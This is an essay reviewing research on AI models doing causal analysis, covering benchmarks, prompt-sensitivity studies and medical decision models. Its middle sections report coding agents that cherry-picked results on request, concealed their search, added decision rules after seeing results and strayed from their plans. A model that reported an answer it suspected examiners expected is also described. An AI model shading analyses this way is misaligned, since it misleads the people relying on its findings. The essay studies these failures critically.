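Seven of the twelve models gave the wrong answer, "no_backdoor", in all three runs. Only Astra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer, "non_id", every time. The reasoning traces (the text that a model generates while working towards an answer) show that models made the same mistake for several reasons. The trace of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), contains the full correct argument, but the model then chose the other answer on the grounds that the exam's author probably expected it. The trace includes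 the comment "the problem might not be that nuanced". Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake by assuming that the effects were linear, which the story never states. Gemini also started from the claim that the subsidy was a valid instrument, but later in its trace it identified that the rule about permeable soil breaks the linear model, and it answered "non_id".

An economist could reasonably object to the marking, because 1 ton is the right average if irrigation has the same effect on every field, and many researchers would state that assumption and use it. The most helpful reply to a policymaker might be "about 1 ton on the fields that respond to the subsidy, and unknown elsewhere", perhaps with a range for the average. *CausalDS* gives no credit for such a reply or for a range of possible effects. The rule is defensible here, since the question asks about all fields and spells out the alternatives.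 But a failing mark shows only that the model's answer claimed too much on this question, and the same model might have written a sensible report if it had been allowed to include an explanation.

### Knowing when to abstain

The realistic exam has 16 tasks where the model should abstain, and the hard exam has 56. The table shows results for eight leading models. The first column covers questions that had a right-or-wrong answer and that the model answered. The other two columns cover every question where the model abstained or should have abstained.

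| Model | Answers correct, realistic exam | Abstention correct, realistic exam | Abstention correct, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 67.2% |
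| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 48.6% |

Most of these models are nearly perfect when an answer exists, but on the realistic exam many of them abstain on only about half of the questions that have no answer. A user who tested such a system only on problems with known solutions would greatly overestimate its reliability.

The realistic column covers only 16 tasks, so the differences between neighbouring models there mean little. Results also depend heavily on the kind of problem. In one kind of unanswerable question, called double negative control, the data include two variables that serve as indirect signs of a hidden confounder. Ten of the twelve models abstain on more than 92% of these tasks. The presence of an instrument misleads the models more often, and scenes built around one account for 502 of the 796 false claims of identification that Leban and colleagues counted.

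A model can write a correct caveat and still not act on it. On a question about fossil reserves, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its trace that an instrument alone doesn't identify the average effect. It still computed an estimate, using an instrument that explained 0.6% of the variation in the treatment, and submitted a number. Someone who read only the caveat would have thought the analysis was careful.

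Repeating the request doesn't reliably help either. Five of the realistic tasks ask directly whether an effect is identified when it isn't. Qwen 3.6 35B abstained in at least one of three runs on every one of these tasks, but in all three runs on only one task. A user who ran it once couldn't tell whether its answer was right. Disagreement between runs is at least a warning sign, but it won't appear if a model makes the same mistake every time.

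The opposite error is to abstain when the effect can be computed. Suppose an unrecorded trait influences both who takes a drug and who dies, but the drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and the trait affects blood pressure only through the drug. An analyst can then use the *front-door* method, which combines the drug's estimated effect on blood pressure with the estimated effect of blood pressure on death, adjusted for the drug. The hard exam has 30 tasks of this type. On those marked right or wrong, the average pass rate was 40.8%, ranging from 86.7% for Astra to 4.2% for Gemma 4 26B. Many models identified the hidden confounder and then abstained. In practice, abstaining would be safer than making a false claim, but a hospital would lose a result that its data could support.

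These rates don't show how often a system would make false claims at work, because that depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. The exam's designers had to choose the share of such questions. In the published material they drew on, 99.6% of effects were identifiable, presumably because researchers rarely publish questions they couldn't answer. The exam also explicitly offers the option to abstain, whereas a manager who asks for the effect of a price rise does not, so systems could well abstain less often in ordinary use.

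### Intervals that are too narrow

Many tasks require a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true effect in 95 cases out of 100. The twelve models produced 2,231 intervals, and only 39% contained the true effect. This share was 79% when the data recorded every variable directly and fell to 29% with the noisiest measurements. Astra's intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time, and this weakness dropped it to fourth place overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

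Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as intervals in about the right place but too narrow. A typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. They describe this as correct estimation with too much confidence, which understates the problem when the true effect is small. Their error measure divides the mistake by one plus the size of the effect, so missing a small effect almost entirely still counts as a small error.

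On one hard question, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". By the benchmark's measure, the error is 0.104/1.121, or about 0.09, well within the accepted 0.25. But the estimate is only a seventh of the true effect, and a doctor who read it would conclude that the treatment does nothing. All eight leading models missed the true value on this question in every run, so asking a second model would have given false reassurance. The models had chosen a suitable method, but measurement noise made the relationship look weaker than it was, and their intervals didn't allow for this.

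Another question has a true effect of 0.42, and in three runs Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. The treatment depends almost entirely on the confounder. Everyone in the lower half of the confounder's range is treated and nobody in the top tenth is, so the positivity requirement fails and any estimate for the whole group relies on extrapolation. A cautious statistician might well decline to give a number. *CausalDS* would mark that as an error, because it uses only the causal graph to decide whether an effect is identifiable. Some of the "false abstentions" in such benchmarks may therefore reflect good judgment, although this one question doesn't show how often that happens.

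### Agents that run their own experiments

In *CausalDS*, the agent can use only the data it receives. But companies already let software run experiments on customers, so it also matters whether an agent can design experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on this in 3,802 episodes. The agent has a budget for observations and experiments, and an experiment uses more of the budget than an observation. It must find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. The variables have random strings for names, so the agent can't rely on textbook knowledge, and the correct answers are known because the data are simulated.

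The hard part is separating direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose a lender's reminder messages make borrowers log in more often, and logging in makes them pay on time. If the lender experiments by sending borrowers more reminders, more of them will pay on time, so reminders will look like a direct cause. To test whether they are, the lender must vary the reminders while holding log-ins fixed. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment.

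Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, interpreted controlled experiments well when someone else had run them. Given data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it identified exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 of 15 cases. When the other variables were free to vary, it did so in 9 of 15, although it could have run better experiments itself. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed it the true causal graph and asked only for the effect sizes, and it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

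Multiplying the budget by 125 raised an agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the agent still rarely ran controlled experiments. It ran none below the top budget, and at that budget only 15% of episodes contained one. A fixed textbook procedure that screens the variables and then runs one controlled experiment on each succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at the benchmark's default budget. For a well-defined task like this one, a short conventional program may be the better tool.

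Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors to gathering the wrong evidence and very few to misreading it. That share is probably too high, because the scoring counts a variable as never tested if the agent assessed it by regression on observational data. These simulations have no hidden confounders, so a regression with the right controls can give the correct answer. Agents with basic statistical tools did very well using regression, and beat the agent with 125 times the budget and no tools. Relying on regression would be much less safe in a hospital or bank, where hidden confounders are the main worry.

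The newest models vary widely. On one shared set of 15 problems, two of six models ran about ten controlled experiments per episode and the other four ran at most one. GPT-6 Astra, which runs them without being told to, found the exact set of causes every time. Three models that had run none averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode after Liu and colleagues added a five-step procedure to the prompt, and their success rates were then 87%, 73% and 40%. A written procedure can evidently get a model to run the right kind of experiment, but it doesn't ensure that the model finds the right causes.

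## How the wording of a request changes the causal conclusion

The exams in the previous section consist of direct causal questions, whereas a manager may assume a causal claim is true and ask for help with a plan based on it. If an AI system's caution depends on how people phrase their requests, a high exam score does not reliably predict the advice they will get.

### Asking for scrutiny and asking for a plan

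*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business scenarios, each with an academic and an advisory version. In one scenario, several global firms cut staff after introducing generative AI, and AI investment correlates with staff cuts at 0.61. The academic version gives these facts and asks whether AI causes the cuts. In the advisory version, the user wants to propose AI to a management meeting as a way to reduce the workforce and asks how to structure the argument. Firm size or industry might explain the correlation, so a careful adviser would mention them.

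A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 for treating the correlation as causal without reservation and 1 for a vague reservation such as "please consider carefully". It got 2 for naming a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder, and 3 for explaining what causal evidence would require, such as a control group. Okumura counts a score of 2 or 3 as cautious. Each model answered each version ten times, for a total of 480 answers. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of academic answers were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of advisory answers.

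Only one of the six advisory prompts in the appendix repeats the statistic. The other five give the model no data, so they don't test whether models drop their caution when asked for advice on the same evidence. The table separates the prompt that includes the statistic from the five that don't.

| Model | Cautious academic answers | Cautious advisory answers, statistic given | Cautious advisory answers, no statistic |
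|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 50 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 50 |

When the advisory prompt included the evidence, three of the four models were as cautious as before. In that prompt the user also asked how to judge the matter, whereas in the other five the user asked for help carrying out or defending a plan. This confounds the experiment, so it can't show which difference mattered. It does show that models almost never question a causal assumption when the user offers no evidence and simply wants help acting on it. This is a risk because people who have already made up their minds tend to ask this way.

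Okumura followed each advisory answer with a one-line request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". Of the answers that had lacked caution, 71.4% (Gemini) to 100% (GPT 5.5) became cautious. The models can evidently produce the caveat, but the request was for causal discussion, which also raises the score. The score doesn't record whether the recommendation changed. In all six scenarios the evidence is too weak for a causal claim, so a model that attached the same warning to every answer could also score well.

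The scenarios all concern companies adopting AI, and none involves treating a patient or making a loan. The prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models under test. Okumura scored 50 answers independently and agreed with the judge on 90% of them, but all 50 were advisory answers from Claude Opus 4.7.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested how the wording of a request affects a model's conclusions when the evidence stays the same. It combined each of four summaries of statistical results with a request for a neutral, honest, brutally critical or significance-seeking reading, and collected 30 answers for each combination. None of the 120 answers about confounded results got the conclusion wrong, whichever request the model received. This is reassuring, but the task was fairly easy because the confounder was among the measured variables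 and the apparent effect had failed a robustness check.

The wording of a request changed the conclusion, though not always in the direction the user was pushing. When the user asked for a brutally critical review, 29 of 30 answers cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect. A hospital that asked for such a review could discard a treatment that works. When the user asked for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 answers were wrong, but most overstated the evidence for *no* effect.

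### Human analysts disagree too

An AI agent or human researcher analyzing a real dataset has many more choices to make than a chatbot given a summary. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not. In a later project, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A reanalysis by George Borjas and Nate Breznau found that the estimates tended to match the researchers' own views on immigration. In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about market quality, and the differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

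Like human analysts, AI agents can disagree about how to analyze the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one S&P 500 fund. They didn't settle on a single best analysis. Since people disagree too, disagreement among agents doesn't show that they are worse than people.

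Researchers can now rerun the same agent with a different instruction. Human analysts who disagree about immigration probably also differ in training and experience, so it's hard to know how much their beliefs affect their conclusions. With an agent, the experimenter can change only the belief. Such runs are also very cheap, which makes it easy to repeat an analysis until it gives a convenient answer.

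### Telling an agent what to believe or what to find

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models. They used the soccer data, a long-running survey of American voters, and a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers. They gave one group of agents neutral instructions, told a second to assume that the hypothesis was probably false, and told a third to assume that it was definitely true. They told a fourth group to search for the most supportive defensible analysis, and a fifth to maximize support by any means and not mention this in the report. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

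Across the three datasets, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical instruction and the most insistent one. Instructions that stated a belief without asking for a search made only a modest difference. The 66-point gap was in the randomized trial, the only dataset where confounding shouldn't be a problem. Random assignment evidently doesn't protect a result from an analyst who tries many models and reports the most favourable one.

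Beliefs had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). AI agents studied whether immigration affects support for welfare, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, Miao and colleagues gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one of them. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap between the agent groups remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

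The logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round and drifted apart afterwards. At one point, two agents saw almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected confounding by differences between countries and added controls. Suspecting a confounder is good practice, but an agent that does so only when a result contradicts its assigned belief will drift towards that belief. Pro-immigration agents also used the number of migrants arriving in a country more often than anti-immigration agents did. That measure usually gave positive estimates, while the number of migrants living in a country usually gave negative ones.

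Most of these belief-driven reports looked sound to reviewers. Another AI model passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Three people with PhD-level statistical training rated each of 40 reports without knowing an AI had written them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates didn't differ significantly between reports reflecting opposing beliefs, so passing review is weak evidence that a causal conclusion is right. Like journal readers, the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 statistical models. Review was also fairly noisy, since the AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on only 28 of the 40 reports.

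### New verdicts from nearly the same estimates

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each agent analysed the data 20 times under each of three prompts. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that immigration does reduce support in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3. With a prompt to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis", the count rose to 18 for Claude Code but only to 5 for Codex. This prompt is an open request to cherry-pick, so the result is better evidence of Claude Code's willingness to comply than of the effect of subtle pressure.

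Claude Code did change its methods. It controlled for the type of welfare system less often (down from 65% to 25%) and made less use of two-way fixed effects (down from 67% to 45%), which remove stable differences between countries and changes common to all of them. It also used ordinary linear regression less often, and less often adjusted for the similarity of observations from the same group, a correction that usually widens the margin of error. Yet the share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. A typical neutral run contained about 53 estimates, roughly ten of them negative and significant, so Claude Code could reach the opposite verdict just by giving those ten more weight.

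A *decision rule* is meant to prevent this by specifying before the analysis what would count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. Eleven of the 20 neutral plans contained such a rule, but only eight of the 20 confirmatory plans did. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules, but their own counts suggest that missing rules explain only part of it.

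| Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Neutral prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contained a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Plan contained no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |
| All runs | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The figures include ranges because Alizadeh and colleagues report "at least 10" supportive verdicts among the 12 runs without a rule, and the remaining counts are calculated by subtraction. Even among runs with a rule, support rose from none to at least six of eight. Writing down a rule evidently gives little protection if the agent already knows which answer the user wants, because it can choose a lenient rule or fail to apply the one it chose. In one run, Claude Code introduced a new rule after seeing the results.

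The third prompt only stated a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, but the average estimates hardly changed. This seems to conflict with what Miao and colleagues found on the same survey. One possible reason is that their agents had to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave a belief more chances to influence the result. The near-identical results in their first round fit this explanation. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, and the agents' underlying models differed. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

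### Auditors, advance plans and many analyses at once

Okumura proposed having one model write the recommendation and another check its causal claims, but didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Bertran and colleagues, who used a language model to audit the full record of each run. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs that included instructions to seek support, and 21% to 23% of the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap in conclusions between the two groups but didn't close it.

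An auditor that sees the full record can notice that an agent tried many analyses and reported the best one, which the reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues could not. It will still struggle to spot a confounder that nobody recorded. The auditor's instructions also affect its conclusions. A cautious bank might write something like the brutally critical request that Balani and Panda tried, which led the model to doubt a real effect almost every time. Anyone setting up an auditor should therefore test it on sound analyses as well as flawed ones.

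Fixing the plan in advance helps only if the plan is detailed. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, as did Miao and colleagues in a follow-up test, but instructions and beliefs still shifted the results. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, most estimates landed close to that team's. But a plan that adjusts for a collider will produce the same wrong answer every time. The agent may also depart from its plan, as Claude Code did when it ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied. It would probably be safer for a person to write the plan and the decision rule before the agent learns which answer anyone hopes for, and then to check that the verdict follows from the rule, though none of these studies tested this.

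Another remedy is to run many reasonable analyses and report them all. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 doing this for the immigration question. Of the 4,392 analyses that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, so someone who saw only one analysis would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

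They also propose an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high).

If only 1% of analyses gave a result as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human teams' analyses and found that 13.5% were below 0.05. Random picks from the agents' analyses would give 5%. They see the higher share as a sign of selective reporting.

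A small m-value shows that a result is unusual, but not that it is wrong. If most agents ignored severity in the earlier drug example, the correct estimate would be the outlier. The set of analyses also depends on the agents and prompts used. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran each paper only once and used a single AI auditor to rate the options. It also could not determine whether an agent had analysed a paper's data or remembered the paper from its training. Running many analyses is probably most useful for finding the choices that change the answer, such as whether to count resident migrants or new arrivals. Someone who knows the subject can then decide which choice fits the question.

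Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish the exact prompts along with their code and data. This takes almost no effort, and readers could then see whether someone had asked the agent for a particular answer.

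## What happened when automated causal conclusions reached medicine

The failures described so far happened in tests, where no patient depended on the answer. As far back as the 1990s, medical software drew conclusions from real patient records, and doctors considered acting on those conclusions.

### A model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate of the models tested. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method.

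The project also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

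The model therefore predicted deaths under usual care, while the hospital needed to know what would happen to a patient it sent home. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die under usual care but 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% would pass any accuracy test on past patients. If the hospital used it to decide whom to send home, the asthmatic patients it sent home would be five times as likely to die.

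Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. None of the features records the treatment a patient received, so an algorithm could not have found the explanation in the data. Someone with enough medical knowledge to doubt the rule had to read it. Their own model, which graphs how each feature affects the predicted risk, found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. These two patterns are harder to judge than the asthma one, and a less careful reader might have accepted them.

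An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The expert has to judge how large the correction should be, because the records contain few asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home. Deleting the term may not be enough, because related features such as wheezing could reflect part of the same pattern.

The fault did not reach patients because the project kept the neural networks out of its planned clinical trial and went ahead only with models that people could read. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one coefficient. They could have corrected the pattern in the neural networks too, but they held the networks back because nobody could tell what else they had learned, which might include a similar rule about pregnant women.

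### Learning a treatment policy from old records

The AI Clinician's causal claim was explicit, unlike the pneumonia model's, because it recommended doses for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but there is little agreement on how much of each to give.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used *reinforcement learning*, which looks for the sequence of decisions that earns the highest total reward. Such software normally learns by trial and error, but the AI Clinician could not experiment on patients, so it learned from records of what doctors had done.

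The training data came from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital. The software divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible combinations. From the records, the software estimated how often each combination in each state led to each next state. Survival scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. The software then calculated which combination had the highest expected score in each state. The full list of these choices is called a *policy*.

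Hidden confounding is as much of a problem here as in any other adjustment. If doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways the states don't capture, the policy will be biased.

The sorting is also somewhat arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned sepsis policies from the same database using 100 states. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend on a technical setting with no medical meaning.

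Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and it recommended less fluid on average. Patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality. Wighton announced the work for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

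### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No hospital had used the policy, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate its value from patients treated by doctors who had never seen it. They used a version of *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. The basic weight for one patient is

w = product over all time blocks of P(treatment | state, new policy) / P(treatment | state, doctors).

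If the new policy always recommends exactly one treatment, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor's choice matched and 0 when it didn't, so a single mismatch removes the patient from the calculation. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time and a stay lasts 13 blocks, only one patient in 2¹³, or 8,192, will match throughout, and that patient will count as 8,192 people.

Gottesman and colleagues used real data to show how severe the problem is. Of their 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average contributed to the estimate, and those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. With one of the methods, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all the others, including the doctors' own. This absurd result arose because the only patients who match that policy are those who needed neither treatment, and they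 tend to survive.

Patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found that this kind of result can be just as misleading, although it looks more direct. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. This seems to favour the policy, but they got the same shape for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone.

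This happens because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended dose levels are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give, so the gap between the recommended and actual dose mostly measures how much a patient received. A small gap therefore means the patient wasn't very sick.

Gottesman and colleagues tested their own policy, not the AI Clinician, and published their paper before the AI Clinician's. Three researchers, including Komorowski, worked on both papers, so the AI Clinician's developers already knew of the warning when they published the system with both kinds of evidence.

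### The developers' reply

The best-known public criticism is *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Jeter and colleagues (2019). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered it point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Jeter and colleagues observed that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this policy's score comes only from the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician is clearly different because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. With the first point, they conceded that the scoring method can reward a bad policy. The second point shows that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from exactly the same selection, but the patients whose treatment matched its advice could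 still have differed from the rest in some other way.

They also reported a simulation in which the model produced a death rate of 22.47%, close to the real rate of 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors would have chosen. A model that fails to separate the severity of illness from the effect of treatment could match the real death rate equally well and still be wrong about what would happen if treatment changed.

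Another argument was that the AI Clinician avoids treatments that doctors almost never use. In 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This is a sensible safeguard against bizarre advice, but it does little to solve the scoring problem, because if doctors follow each recommendation 5% of the time, the chance of three matches in a row is 1 in 8,000.

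Some of the objections to the critique are fair. Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, so their results couldn't show whether the original findings were reproducible. Their sample also excluded the decision whether to start a drug at all, which is one of the harder choices in sepsis.

There was less disagreement about safety than the tone of the debate suggests. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and stressed that they had evaluated it only on past records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later describes an interface for showing the system's recommendations to clinicians, as a first step towards using it in practice.

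A large randomized trial has since tested the general direction of the advice. According to clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, it compared early vasopressors and restricted fluids with more fluid and later vasopressors in emergency patients with septic shock, and found no difference in mortality after 90 days. This makes a large benefit from the AI Clinician's average recommendation less likely, but it doesn't refute the system, which adjusts doses to each patient and covers intensive care.

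### What later studies changed

Some researchers carried on as before. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again found lower mortality when doctors' doses were close to the model's, and suggested that following the model could improve survival.

The OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), was more careful. It examined only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one. The software therefore made one yes-or-no choice each hour instead of choosing among 25 options every four hours. Kalimouttou and colleagues developed the rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

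The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients in those hospitals, while doctors gave it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Unmeasured confounders could still bias this estimate, because it compares patients whose doctors happened to agree with the software with patients whose doctors didn't.

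A confounder would not have to be very strong to explain the result. If 0.81 were a risk ratio, its E-value would be about 1.8. Death was common in these patients, so the actual risk ratio is probably closer to 1 and its E-value lower. The source of the infection and the time it took to control that source are plausible confounders, and the model used neither.

Kalimouttou and colleagues looked for signs of confounding. One of their checks used an outcome that the rule shouldn't affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. An apparent effect would reveal an error in the analysis. But the check is weak against the main worry, confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both odd and even blocks. A better check would use an outcome that severity affects but vasopressin doesn't.

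*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, reports that randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs in septic shock found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). It considers the OVISS benefit larger than expected and advises caution. It also acknowledges that timing may matter, which those trials mostly didn't test, so both results could be right.

The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a more direct test of timing. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between adding vasopressin while the dose of other vasopressors is still low and waiting until that dose is four times as high. The trial compares deaths within 28 days. It doesn't test the OVISS rule itself, but a clear result would show whether starting earlier helps.

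The conclusion is already influencing medical advice. The clinical review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* cites OVISS among the evidence for starting vasopressin earlier than guidelines recommend. The OVISS researchers plan to put the model into clinical use, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A causal claim can therefore affect treatment through published papers before any hospital installs the software.

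### An improvement that disappeared

A stroke study shows how easily this kind of analysis can produce a convincing false result. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to choose among six drug strategies for preventing clots. The reward depended mainly on how disabled a patient was after three months. In one version of the analysis, the learned policy scored 0.0101 points higher than the doctors (p = 0.0002).

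Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The advantage shrank to 0.0025 points and was no longer statistically significant. In an analysis of disability after one year, the advantage also fell, from 0.0133 to about zero.

Rhee attributes this to severity hidden in the reward, the same confounder as in the earlier drug example. Subtracting a forecast made before treatment shouldn't change the gap between two policies, because both policies would treat the same patients. The gap did change, which suggests that the scoring method had failed to separate severity from treatment even though severity was in the data. But the new reward also dropped separate terms for death and for near-complete recovery, so the subtraction may not explain the whole change.

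The false improvement had an E-value of 18, about as high as the one for smoking and lung cancer. According to Rhee, this happened because E-values concern only confounders missing from the data. But Rhee also calculated this E-value from the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so it mostly reflects how precise the estimate was. An agent that reported such an E-value would give readers false confidence.

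This preprint has a single author, who works at a company, and uses data from one country's registry. Its correction may remove some real treatment benefit along with the bias. Rhee built the policies to test evaluation methods and did not intend to use them on patients.

### Associations produced in bulk

Reinforcement learning takes some expertise, but a researcher can test whether one variable is associated with one disease in minutes. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) makes this especially easy because it publishes thousands of people's survey answers, examination findings and laboratory results. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) identified 341 papers from a ten-year period that used the survey to link a single factor to a single condition. The number averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021 and reached 190 in roughly the first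 nine months of 2024.

Many of the papers left out other causes of the disease or used only some of the available years of data without explaining why. When Suchak and colleagues corrected 28 associations with depression for the number of tests, only 13 remained statistically significant. The evidence for the other 15 is much weaker than it appears in each paper, though they may still be real. The correction accounts only for chance, so confounding could still explain some of the 13.

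Mendelian randomization is supposed to be safer, because people inherit genetic variants more or less at random. In the simplest version, the variant is an instrument, like the irrigation subsidy earlier. An analyst divides the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the exposure. Suppose a variant raises body weight by 0.1 units and the risk score for a disease by 0.02. The estimated effect of one unit of weight on the risk score is then 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

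This is correct only if the variant affects the disease solely through weight. If half of the 0.02 comes from the variant's effect on smoking, the true figure is 0.1. The two numbers used in the calculation would be the same either way, so someone has to know what else the variant does.

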